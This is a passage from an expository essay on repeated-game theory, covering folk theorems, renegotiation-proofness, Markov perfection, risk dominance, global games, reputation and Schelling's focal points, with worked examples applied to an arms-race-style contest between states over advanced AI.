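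Suppose each state can also break off relations, and that if either does, both get 0 for that round. Both racing is still an equilibrium of a single round, at 1 each, but so is both breaking off, since a state whose rival has broken off gets 0 whatever it does. In a contest of exactly ten rounds, without discounting, the states can hold back for seven rounds and race for the last three if each threatens to break off for all remaining rounds after any cheating. A state that cheats in round seven gets 5 and then nothing, while one that keeps to the plan gets 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 6, from that round on. An analyst who left the option to break off out of the table would have confidently predicted ten rounds of racing.

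Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, weakened the condition. A threat against one player in the final rounds is enough if that player's conduct can then be used to reward or punish a second player, and so on until the threats cover everyone.

Doubt about the rival also stops the unraveling. Fudenberg and Maskin's use of slightly "crazy" players, described above, builds on *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), in which one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player reveals that it is rational, both will defect until the end, so a rational player has good reason to behave as if it were committed to tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the type they study, the number of rounds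 in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players must therefore cooperate in most rounds.

This is a firm prediction of cooperation, which is rare in the theory of repeated games, but it only holds when many rounds remain. With the payoffs used here and a 10 per cent doubt, the formula from Kreps and colleagues guarantees that the suspected player copies tit-for-tat as long as more than 62 rounds remain. With a 1 per cent doubt, the figure is 602. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and cooperation may well last much closer to the end. However, the theorem does not guarantee cooperation in a contest between states that lasts ten or twenty annual rounds.

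The kind of doubt matters as well as its size. If each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, Kreps and colleagues find some equilibria with long cooperation and others without it. Fudenberg and Maskin thought an analyst could use this dependence to defend or reject an equilibrium by asking how plausible the required irrationality is. Benoît and Krishna call this view mistaken, and their later work recovers every outcome with a single type of irrational player, who is indifferent among all results.

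Elections raise a related problem if a leader cares only about what happens while in office. The government in the first example had a discount factor of 0.855. A 20 per cent chance of losing office each year would lower its leader's discount factor to 0.684, which is still enough for grim trigger. The chance would have to be above 42 per cent to push it below 0.5. A leader in a final term is a harder case because the last round is known. Benoît and Krishna derive a folk theorem for players whose finite lives overlap, so that somebody with a future to lose is always present. Whether this describes a government depends on whether officials who will stay on can reward or restrain a departing president.

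### Shifting payoffs and larger groups

The usual form of the folk theorem assumes that the stage game never changes, but in a contest over technology, what a state does this year affects what its options are worth next year. Game theorists call this a stochastic game, in which payoffs depend on the current situation, and the players' actions and chance together determine the next one.

The extra structure does not, in general, narrow the predictions. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a version of the theorem for such games and found that very patient players are in much the same position as in an ordinary repeated game, although they have many more ways to deviate. The result requires that the present situation have little effect on the distant future. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto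 (2009) extend it to players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions. Their central condition is that no single player can stop the game from moving among all its situations, which lets the other players limit the present's effect on the distant future. A lead in chip design that passes back and forth between two countries would satisfy this condition, but a lead that its owner could make permanent would not.

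Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They shorten the time between moves but keep the pace at which the situation changes the same, so players can respond to each other many times before it changes significantly. For governments, it therefore matters how many chances they would have to react to a violation before the balance of power shifted.

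An observer can sometimes rule out cooperation more easily in a larger group, because each member's cheating is harder to spot and punish. Suppose that each member of a treaty gets 3 per round by complying, and that inspectors visit a few members at random each round. A member that cheats gets 5 per round until a visit exposes it and 1 per round afterward. Complying is the better choice if the chance of a visit is at least (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the discount factor. When δ is 0.9, that threshold is one in nine, so one visit per round can sustain compliance among nine members but not ten.

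Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove a far more general result of this kind. They compare the players' impatience, 1 − δ, with the amount of information that monitoring provides per player. If impatience is relatively large, every equilibrium is close to what players would do if they ignored the future. If it is small enough and inspections are random, a folk theorem holds. They also find that threatening everyone with a general collapse is nearly useless in a large group, because the patience it requires grows almost exponentially with the group's size. Their example of a large group that sustains cooperation is the Quebec maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers and controls over 90 per cent of Canadian output. The cartel searches the premises of members who break its rules, impounds their syrup, and can eventually seize their farms. Sugaya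 and Wolitzky know of no evidence that the producers comply because they fear a price war.

Members who will cheat no matter what make the problem worse. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) assume that each member of a large population has some small chance of being one. Cooperation then fails if a committed cheat always does better than the average member. Paying those who contribute to a public good doesn't solve this, since a member who neither contributes nor pays anyone still does better than average. Fining those who don't contribute can solve it. On this account, an AI treaty among a hundred states would need a penalty that hurts the violator more than everybody else, such as cutting off its chip supply. A threat by all the others to resume racing would not be enough.

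These results matter little for the two states at the center of the argument about AI, because with only two players it is obvious whom to punish, and a general collapse of cooperation is the same as a targeted sanction. They matter more if the real players are a few dozen companies and governments. The analyst has to decide who the players are before writing down any payoffs.

### A victory that ends the contest

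The condition most likely to fail in a race for advanced AI is that there will always be another round. Suppose each government weights next year's payoffs at 0.9 as long as the contest continues, and that each year there is a chance *h* that one side wins so completely that nothing afterwards depends on what either does. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × (1 − *h*). If *h* is above 44 per cent, this factor is below 0.5, the threshold for permanent restraint, and no punishment can keep both states holding back in every round. If *h* is 20 per cent, the factor is 0.72 and restraint is still an equilibrium.

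Rasmusen points out that if the risk changes from year to year, the folk theorem's conclusions still hold as long as the highest yearly risk is small enough. They fail if the risk climbs towards certainty, even if it never reaches it.

The calculation with *h* leaves out the winner's prize. Rasmusen says that a lump sum paid when the game ends has no effect on behavior if the players cannot influence when that happens. But in an AI race they can, because a state improves its chance of winning by racing. Suppose that holding back never ends the contest, victory is worth 10 per round forever, and a state that races alone has a probability *w* of winning in that round. If it fails, both race from then on and get 1 per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping to the agreement is worth 30. Racing is worth 5 + 0.9 × (100*w* + 10(1 − *w*)), or 14 + 81*w*. Racing is therefore better if *w* is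 above about 20 per cent.

Under the ordinary folk theorem, patience makes restraint possible because a state that breaks the agreement is punished in the future. Here the winner keeps its prize forever and has nobody left to fear, so greater patience soon stops being enough to prevent a violation. With these numbers, once *w* is above two ninths, or about 22 per cent, a state will break the agreement however much it cares about the future.

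### Why disarmed peace is rare

Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, build a theory of war and arming on this reversal. They ask why long periods of disarmed peace are rare when the folk theorem implies that patient states should be able to disarm and share what they are fighting over. If the theorem applies anywhere, it should apply to states, which are few, last a long time, interact repeatedly, and employ diplomats to coordinate and soldiers to plan. In an ordinary repeated game, one could always attribute the rarity of disarmed peace to failures of diplomacy, since an equilibrium exists in which the states live in disarmed peace in odd years and fight in even ones. Caro-Burnett and colleagues exclude that explanation by assuming that states never settle on an equilibrium if another would make both better off, and ask whether arms and wars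 still occur.

In one model, two countries dispute a resource that renews itself every round. Each chooses how much to arm, and its chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total arms. They can then settle, dividing the resource in proportion to their arms, or fight, which destroys part of it. In randomly selected rounds, the winner of a fight can also eliminate the loser for a fixed cost.

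If elimination is permanent, more patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain, and war with extremely heavy arming becomes unavoidable for states that care almost as much about the future as the present. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the resource is worth 2 per round, so an unarmed country at peace gets 1. If it secretly arms a little, it is certain to beat an unarmed rival. The fight destroys half of that round's resource, leaving the attacker with 1, the same as in peace. Eliminating the rival lowers the attacker's payoff by 20, but the attacker then gets an extra 1 in every later round by keeping the whole resource. Those later gains are worth a total of 9 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, which is too little to justify the attack, but 99 when δ is 0.99, which is more than enough.

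If the loser eventually recovers, moderately patient states can keep the peace, at least for a time, when elimination costs enough, and otherwise the model produces cycles of peace, arming, war and revival. If elimination is impossible but the value of the resource varies, states may arm when the value is high and disarm when it falls, without ever fighting. Patient enough states can stay disarmed throughout. Caro-Burnett and colleagues give examples of each part of the mechanism, including Napoleon's return from Elba, Iraq's rebuilding after the 1991 Gulf War, and the escalation over the Suez Canal in 1956.

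The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The model also assumes that diplomacy always works, which excludes any equilibrium in which both countries do worse than they could. Still, unlike an appeal to the folk theorem alone, the model makes a prediction that historians could find to be false. It implies that where a state can permanently eliminate its rival, the more far-sighted pairs of states should be the ones that fight.

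For AI, the result depends on whether the first state to build a much more capable system could keep its rival from ever catching up or would lead for only a few years. In the first case, the more a state values the future, the less reason it has to hold back. In the second, much cooperation may survive, and the forecaster must again choose among equilibria. Which case applies depends on how quickly rivals can copy a breakthrough, whether a lead in AI translates into military control, and what each government believes about both, not on the payoffs of a single round. Someone who predicts a race because the winner will take everything may be right, but that prediction depends on a claim about the technology, which engineers and intelligence analysts can check better than game theorists can.

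## Can stricter definitions of equilibrium pick one outcome?

Game theorists have tried to reduce the number of outcomes the folk theorem allows by using stricter definitions of equilibrium. These definitions, called refinements, are meant to exclude equilibria that sensible players would not play. If a well-founded refinement left only one equilibrium, an analyst could predict behavior from payoffs.

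Subgame perfection rules out very little, since two patient players can still sustain every payoff above the minmax level with credible threats. Later proposals add an assumption about how players talk, remember, learn or make mistakes, and that assumption usually does more than the payoffs to determine which outcome remains.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

Grim trigger is subgame perfect, but its threat can fail to deter if the states can renegotiate. Suppose two states in the repeated prisoner's dilemma have held back for years, and A then races once. Under grim trigger, both now race forever and get 1 per round, although they could still get 3 each by returning to restraint. A could propose that they overlook the violation, and B would gain by agreeing. But if A expects B to agree, A has no reason to fear the punishment. Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*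 (2006), call it a paradox that players who can always negotiate a return to a good agreement may be unable to sustain the best one.

In the ten-round contest described earlier, the states held back for seven rounds because each threatened to break off relations after any cheating. If they can talk after a violation, they will agree to race instead, which gives each of them 1 per round rather than 0. The threat is then no longer credible, so the possibility of renegotiation leaves only one predicted outcome in this game, ten rounds of racing.

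*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin 1989) and *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (Bernheim and Ray 1989) independently proposed the same condition for infinitely repeated games. An equilibrium prescribes a future after every possible history. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and no two of its prescribed futures are such that both players prefer the same one. Grim trigger fails because both states prefer the future prescribed when no violation has occurred to the future prescribed after a violation.

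Farrell conjectured in 1983 that permanent defection would be the only renegotiation-proof outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 1986 version of van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* showed that patient players can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome with punishments that benefit the punisher. A reviewer of the 1989 version called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong".

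The payoffs used so far, with δ at 0.9, show how such a punishment works. If A races once, it must hold back for one round while B races, and then both hold back again. When the punishment starts, A's future payoffs are worth 27 and B's are worth 32. Cancelling the punishment would give each of them 30, so B refuses. If A violates the agreement, it gets 5, then 0, then the payoffs from mutual restraint, for a discounted total of 29.3, which is less than the 30 it would get by complying. A also prefers accepting the punishment, worth 27, to racing during that round and being punished in the next, worth 25.3.

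Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that, in the prisoner's dilemma, van Damme's cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame perfect. With the payoffs here, the threshold therefore stays at 0.5. At that discount factor, a one-round penance is too mild, but a penance is just harsh enough if a public lottery gives it a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round.

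The weak condition therefore rules out some strategies in the prisoner's dilemma but no payoffs. Permanent racing also meets the condition, because it prescribes the same future after every history, so the players never have a better one to switch to. The condition excludes more in other games. For instance, Farrell and Maskin find that two firms competing on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least almost a third of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general conditions and repaired it by making the conditions slightly more demanding.

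Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, which removes an equilibrium if, at any point, both players would prefer some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, only efficient payoffs survive, meaning those that no alternative could improve for both. This rules out permanent racing but allows permanent restraint. It also allows the lopsided regime in which A races alone every fourth round, since any change that helped B would hurt A. An analyst who accepted the strong version could rule out a permanent race, but A's average payoff could still be anywhere from just above 1 to just under 4⅓.

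The strong version rules out the race by assuming that the players are good negotiators who never stay with an arrangement when both prefer a credible alternative. Caro-Burnett and colleagues made a similar assumption about diplomacy to ask why wars still happen. A forecaster trying to find out whether two governments can negotiate their way out of a race cannot assume that they can.

Theorists also disagree about what successful renegotiation involves. In some games, including the one with two firms competing on price, no equilibrium satisfies the strong version. Farrell and Maskin concede that it may be too demanding, because it lets one equilibrium eliminate another even when the first is not credible. For some intermediate discount factors, Bernheim and Ray's alternative allows only cyclic behavior in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, renegotiation-proof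 outcomes always exist, and a single social norm can contain all of them. Under these theories, the outcomes two states can reach depend on details such as whether one state can agree to forgive and then insist on the original punishment.

### Ignoring past conduct

Markov perfection is much more restrictive. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, every player uses such a strategy, and the strategies are best replies to one another from every point in the game. Two states with the same chips, models and weapons must therefore behave the same way whether they have kept a treaty for twenty years or broke it last month.

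In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, past moves do not change the payoffs of later rounds, so states using Markov strategies cannot punish each other for racing. The only Markov perfect equilibrium is to race in every round, however patient the states are. Markov perfection thus restores a single prediction, but only by excluding the threat of punishment, which was the only reason either state had to hold back. Farrell and Maskin call the view that history cannot matter "extreme", because it would rule out all threats and all cooperation based on repetition. In the repeated stag hunt, where restraint needs no threats, Markov perfection still allows both permanent restraint and permanent racing.

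Some punishment is still possible if a violation changes the situation. Suppose a year of secret racing gives A a lead in chips. B may then race because A is ahead, and A may decide not to race in the first place because it expects this response. But B cannot impose sanctions on A for a violation that left the balance of power unchanged.

Analysts often use Markov perfection because it is simple and makes large models manageable. It can also be realistic where players have no way to coordinate on a punishment, as in a market with many small firms. It is a strong assumption for two governments that keep records of each other's promises. The result also depends partly on what the analyst includes in the model. Suppose a violation leads B to expel A's inspectors. If the model includes the inspectors' presence because it affects what each state can do next, the violation can affect later behavior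 even under Markov perfection.

### The best equilibrium or the safest one

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among equilibria without restricting threats. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk dominant if its action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action.

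In the stag hunt, joint restraint is payoff dominant because it gives each state 4, while racing gives 3. But as calculated earlier, restraint is worthwhile only if the other state is at least 75 per cent likely to hold back too. If that likelihood is 50 per cent, restraint gives 2 on average and racing gives 3, so racing is risk dominant.

Comparing what a state loses when it alone leaves each equilibrium gives the same result. A state that races when the other holds back gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1. A state that holds back when the other races loses 3. The equilibrium with the larger loss, here mutual racing, is risk dominant. If joint restraint were worth more than 6, a state would lose more than 3 by leaving it, and restraint would be both payoff dominant and risk dominant.

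Neither criterion follows from rationality alone. Payoff dominance makes sense if each state is confident that the other will look for the best joint outcome, but states in a stag hunt lack that confidence. Risk dominance assumes that each state thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action, which is implausible when a state has watched its rival for decades. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when the criteria conflict, but Harsanyi dropped that priority in a 1995 theory. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, extend risk dominance to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and find that, for many combinations of payoffs and discount factors, no cooperative equilibrium passes the test.

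### Slightly different estimates

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome by dropping the assumption that the players know the payoffs exactly. Such games are called global games.

Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the stag hunt and then dividing by 4 changes no state's best choice. Racing is then worth 0, holding back together 0.25 and holding back alone −0.75. More generally, let holding back together be worth θ, holding back alone θ − 1, and racing 0. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, use this game, with an attack in place of restraint, to explain Carlsson and van Damme's result. If both states know θ and it is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria. Now suppose that θ could be almost anything, including values below 0 and above 1,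 and that each state privately receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. A state with an estimate clearly below 0 races, because it would rather race even if the other held back.
2. A state with an estimate just above 0 thinks that the other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. The other is therefore at least about 50 per cent likely to race, and holding back would bring an average of about −0.5 at best. So this state races too.
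3. A state with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and thinks it at least about 50 per cent likely that the other's estimate is in the range where states race. So it races as well. The argument continues upwards until the estimate reaches 0.5, where holding back with a 50 per cent chance of being joined is worth exactly 0.
4. The same argument works downwards from 1. A state with an estimate above 1 holds back even if it will be alone. A state just below 1 thinks the other at least about 50 per cent likely to do so, and holds back too, and so on down to 0.5.

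A state therefore races if its estimate is below 0.5 and holds back if it is above. When θ is 0.25, as in the stag hunt, both states race, however accurate their estimates are. Tiny private uncertainty about the payoffs removes the equilibrium both states prefer, even though both are sure that joint restraint is better than racing.

The result depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied a version in which both states also see a public assessment of θ. As the errors shrink, the private estimates become far more accurate than the public one, but the public one still affects what the states do because each knows that the other has seen it. With private estimates of 0.25 and very small errors, both states hold back if the public figure is above about 0.63 and race if it is below. So a published report on the dangers of AI could in principle determine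 which equilibrium two governments play, even if both had better information of their own. But in this model public assessments also become accurate as the errors shrink, so a public figure that far from the truth would be extremely rare.

### Rare mistakes

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, reached the risk-dominant outcome in a different way. The players in their models usually do what would have worked well against recent behavior and occasionally make mistakes, rather than reasoning about each other's estimates.

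Suppose twenty states play the stag hunt in pairs every year. Each looks at how many of the twenty held back last year and takes the best reply, but with a 1 per cent chance it does the opposite. If all of them are holding back, six mistakes in the same year reduce the share holding back below 75 per cent, and everyone switches to racing the next year. If all of them are racing, it takes sixteen mistakes in the same year to return them to restraint. Because restraint is much easier to leave than racing, the states will spend nearly all their time racing over a long enough period.

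But six or more mistakes out of twenty would happen only about once in 29 million years. Until then, the states would remain in whichever equilibrium they started in, so a forecaster would learn more from their history than from the theory. If each state instead had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake each year, the wait would be about 90 years.

The theory also assumes that all mistakes are equally likely. Suppose a state that meant to hold back raced by mistake only once in a million years, while a state that meant to race still had a 1 per cent chance of holding back by mistake. Racing would then become the easier equilibrium to leave, and the long-run prediction would reverse. Counting mistakes also does not help much to pick an equilibrium when two states respond only to each other's last move, because a single mistake can start a shift in either direction.

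### Building a reputation

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1989 that reputation can select an outcome when one player is much more patient than its opponents. Suppose A plays the stag hunt against a new opponent every round. Each opponent has seen all of A's past moves but cares only about its own round. The opponents also start with the belief that there is a 1 per cent chance that A holds back no matter what.

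An opponent races only if it thinks A is at most 75 per cent likely to hold back in that round. If A holds back anyway, the next opponent should multiply its probability that A always holds back by at least 4/3. If that probability starts at 1 per cent, this can happen at most sixteen times, because a seventeenth increase would push it above 100 per cent. So even if A is not committed to restraint, it can hold back every time, knowing that no more than sixteen opponents will race.

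With δ at 0.99, this guarantees A an average payoff of at least 3.4 in every equilibrium, so permanent racing, which gives A only 3, is no longer an equilibrium. With δ at 0.9, the guarantee is only about 0.7 and rules out no equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reputation for restraint does not help A against such opponents at any discount factor, because they race whatever they expect A to do.

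The argument weakens when B is the same state every round and as patient as A. B may then race even if it expects A to hold back this year, because B also cares about how its move will affect later rounds. It might fear what an uncommitted A would do next, or want a reputation of its own. A could therefore hold back for far more than sixteen rounds without B joining it, and many equilibria can survive. The United States and China are closer to this case than to a patient state facing a series of short-lived opponents.

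Some results apply to two patient players, but they depend on exactly what each player suspects about the other. As described earlier, Fudenberg and Maskin could reach almost any outcome by changing the kind of irrationality that the players suspect in each other. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) proves the result mentioned earlier for games of common interest. It assumes that each player thinks the other may be following a fixed strategy that responds only to the last few rounds. If the game goes on long enough, both players then get close to the best outcome in every equilibrium where neither player randomises. The stag hunt is a game of common interest, so this result selects restraint even when risk dominance selects racing.

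### An unrefinable folk theorem

In these examples, small doubts lead to a single prediction, but different doubts lead to different predictions. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that this is true in general. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the others will do, where the others are also choosing best replies to beliefs of this kind. Both actions in the stag hunt are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz show that a small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. The change can be confined to beliefs about others' beliefs, many layers deep, where no researcher could observe it.

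They illustrate this with the e-mail game, which Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1989. Suppose θ is 0.4, so holding back is a state's best choice only if the other is at least 60 per cent likely to hold back too. A learns the value of θ, and its computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

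Before the exchange, the two states thought θ was equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4, and at −0.4 A would race and send nothing. If B receives no message, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A is racing, so B races. If A has sent a message and heard nothing back, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the message never arrived and that B is racing, so A races too. The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations, so both states always race when θ is 0.4.

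Suppose instead that the alternative value was 1.2, at which A would hold back whatever B did. If B receives no message, it believes there is a two-thirds chance that the value is 1.2 and A is holding back. B therefore holds back too, and the same chain of reasoning leads both states to hold back after any number of messages. After fifty confirmations, the states have almost the same beliefs as in the first case. Each knows that θ is 0.4, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. Their behavior is still the opposite of what it was in the first case, because the alternative value is different, even though both states have known since the first message that it is not the true one.

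Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a change as small only if the true payoffs were very likely from the start, but in both versions of the e-mail game the alternative had a 50 per cent chance. Under their standard, a small change can select only the risk-dominant outcome, which is racing here. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no earlier stage with probabilities that everyone agrees on. That seems likely to be true of two governments thinking about a technology that neither has built yet.

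Weinstein and Yildiz (2009, published 2013) extend the result to repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* and call it an "unrefinable folk theorem". Their construction applies to any equilibrium of a repeated game with discounting. If the equilibrium is both states playing grim trigger, for example, the construction starts with a government whose payoffs make grim trigger its only sensible plan. A second government is nearly certain that the payoffs are the ordinary ones and that its rival is of the first kind. Grim trigger is a best reply to grim trigger, and the second government's small remaining doubt breaks any tie in favor of grim trigger, so that is its only sensible plan too. A third government is nearly certain that it faces one of the second kind, and so on.

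After fifty steps, each government is nearly certain of the ordinary payoffs, nearly certain that its rival is too, and so on through about fifty layers. Grim trigger is the only rationalizable plan for each, and each expects the other to follow it. But the same construction works for "always race" and for the lopsided regime, because those are equilibria too. An analyst who knew fifty layers of the governments' beliefs almost exactly still couldn't tell which of the three they would play. This holds even if both governments are certain that the game is repeated, know its discount factor, and are unsure only about the payoffs of a single round.

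Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that the 2007 test is often too demanding, because it drops every assumption about payoffs that the players might share. If some facts are common knowledge, firmer predictions may be possible. But in repeated games, players would have to share more than knowledge of the discount factor and the repeated structure, since the unrefinable folk theorem holds even when both are common knowledge.

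Refinements are still useful despite these results, because they make explicit the assumptions behind a prediction. Someone who uses a global game to predict a race has to assume that governments form their estimates of the danger mostly in private. A critic can answer by pointing to a public assessment that both governments have read and that each knows the other has read. Someone who predicts that a treaty will collapse because both sides would cancel its punishments has to assume that the injured state would gain by forgiving. A critic may be able to rebut this by pointing to terms in the treaty that compensate the injured state at the violator's expense.

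## How do focal points settle which equilibrium is played?

The refinements above depend on payoffs, beliefs and mistakes, so renaming the actions would not change which equilibria they select. But people often use the names to coordinate. Suppose two people must each say "heads" or "tails" without consulting each other, and both win a prize if their answers match. Swapping the labels leaves the payoff table unchanged, so a theory based only on payoffs has to treat the two answers alike. Under such a theory, the players can do no better than each toss a coin, which gives a match half the time. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, put this problem to an informal sample, and 36 people chose heads while 6 chose tails. Two of them picked at random would match about 75 per cent of the time.

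Heads is a focal point, an outcome that players all expect because it stands out to each of them. Schelling thought that focal points could also help explain where armies stop and what negotiators settle for. If he was right, focal points give players a reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another, which the folk theorem does not.

### Meeting without an appointment

Schelling's best-known example is a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. When Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. He noted that Grand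 Central may have been popular because he ran the survey in New Haven, Connecticut.

Some of his other problems had no setting. When he asked for any positive number, two fifths of respondents wrote 1. When he asked for an amount of money, 12 out of 41 wrote $1,000,000, and all but three answers were powers of ten.

A focal point usually has to be unique as well as noticeable. Schelling asked people to imagine parachuting into unfamiliar country and having to find a companion with the same map. On maps with many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

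A payoff table contains none of this information. If the parachutists don't mind how far they walk, they are equally happy to meet anywhere, so an analyst who knew their payoffs exactly would still need the map to predict where they would meet. The analyst would also need to know something about the parachutists. Schelling remarks that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its center, but only someone who knows mathematics would expect to meet at the center of gravity of an irregular one. Similarly, two governments with different histories may not find the same line obvious.

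### When the players want different outcomes

States that would both gain from a limit on their rivalry usually disagree about which limit to adopt. Schelling studied this problem as tacit bargaining, in which the parties cannot communicate fully or at all. In his simplest version, two players each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. B gets less from matching on heads than on tails, but 15 of 22 people in B's position chose heads, as did 16 of 22 in A's.

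Pairs drawn at random from these answers would match 58 per cent of the time, and A would average $1.66 and B $1.25. If both had tossed coins, each would also have averaged $1.25, so only A gained from the convention of saying heads first. Saying heads was still B's best choice, because most of the A's were going to say it. Schelling describes each player as "the prisoner or the beneficiary" of their mutual expectations.

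In another problem, two commanders each drew the line on a map that their troops would occupy. Both wanted territory, but overlapping lines or a gap between them would cause a clash. More than 60 per cent of the respondents on each side drew their line exactly along a river on the map. Of the 56 possible pairings that Schelling counted among the other respondents, 55 failed to agree.

The way a problem is described can move the focal point. Schelling told two players that they had incomes of $100 and $150 and owed $25 in tax between them. Without communicating, each had to write down a share, and if the shares came to less than $25, each would have to pay the full $25. Most people split the tax $10 to $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most chose an equal split instead. The extra facts made the incomes less prominent without changing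 the sums at stake.

Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk, because most negotiations have a range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. At any point within that range, at least one side would concede a little more if pressed, and the other side often knows it. Each therefore needs a reason to stop that the other will recognise. A negotiator who has come down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but one who comes down to 49 appears ready to keep conceding. A retreating army can make a stand at a river for the same reason.

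Precedents, round numbers and a mediator's proposal can all give negotiators a focal point to settle on. Schelling cites the contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency that the Allies set up during the Second World War. After considering many formulas, its members settled on 1 per cent of gross national product. This was the simplest formula, but also the one the United States preferred. A powerful state can sometimes choose which outcome will stand out, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the focal point and how much to power.

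### What controlled experiments found

In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) separated what people like from what they use to coordinate. They asked 88 people to answer a series of open questions however they wanted, and asked another 90 to try to match the answers of an unknown partner. The most common number was 7 in the first group (11 per cent) and 1 in the second (40 per cent). The most common color was blue in the first group (39 per cent) and red in the second (59 per cent). Asked for a day of the year, 6 per cent of the first group and 44 per cent of the second named Christmas.

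If the second group had only been guessing what others would spontaneously pick, they should have written 7 and blue. They seem instead to have looked for an answer that a simple rule would single out, and trusted their partners to look for the same rule. A popular answer still does not guarantee a match. With 40 per cent choosing 1 and the rest scattered over many numbers, two people would both choose 1 only 16 per cent of the time.

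In these games, players don't care which answer they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when players care slightly. They had pairs choose between X and Y, paid them only if they matched, and told each player what both would receive. In the equal version, everyone who matched got $5. In the unequal versions, matching on X paid the second player more, and matching on Y paid the first player more by the same amount.

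| Payment for matching on X (first player, second player) | First players who chose X | Second players who chose X | Chance that a random pair matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to push the matching rate below the 50 per cent that coin tosses would have produced. At that difference, most players chose the option that paid the other person more, so they often failed to match. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players chose the option that paid themselves more, and again they often failed to match.

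The pattern might reverse because giving way becomes less attractive as the larger payment grows. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability *p* that the other player will choose the option that pays that other player more. Giving way earns 5*p* on average and insisting earns 5.10(1 − *p*), so giving way is better if *p* is above 50.5 per cent. When the larger payment is $6, *p* has to be above 54.5 per cent, and when it is $10, above two thirds. A mild suspicion that the other player is selfish is enough to make a player give up ten cents, but not $5. Crawford and colleagues explain their results partly with a model of this kind, in which people think only a step or two ahead.

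These results are evidence against expecting a convenient label to settle a conflict between states, because states' interests in any particular limit are never exactly equal. They also suggest that Schelling's informal sample, in which most of the B's accepted the smaller prize, overstated the power of focal points. But Crawford's players could not talk to each other, whereas states usually can.

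Andrea Isoni and colleagues studied bargaining with communication in 2014. Their players negotiated against a deadline over how to divide valuable objects on a shared table. An object's position on the table did not affect its value. Players strongly tended to agree on divisions that wasted nothing and were as equal as possible, even when the positions suggested a different division. The positions mattered mainly when more than one such division was available, and then they often determined which one the players chose.

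### Why armies withheld poison gas

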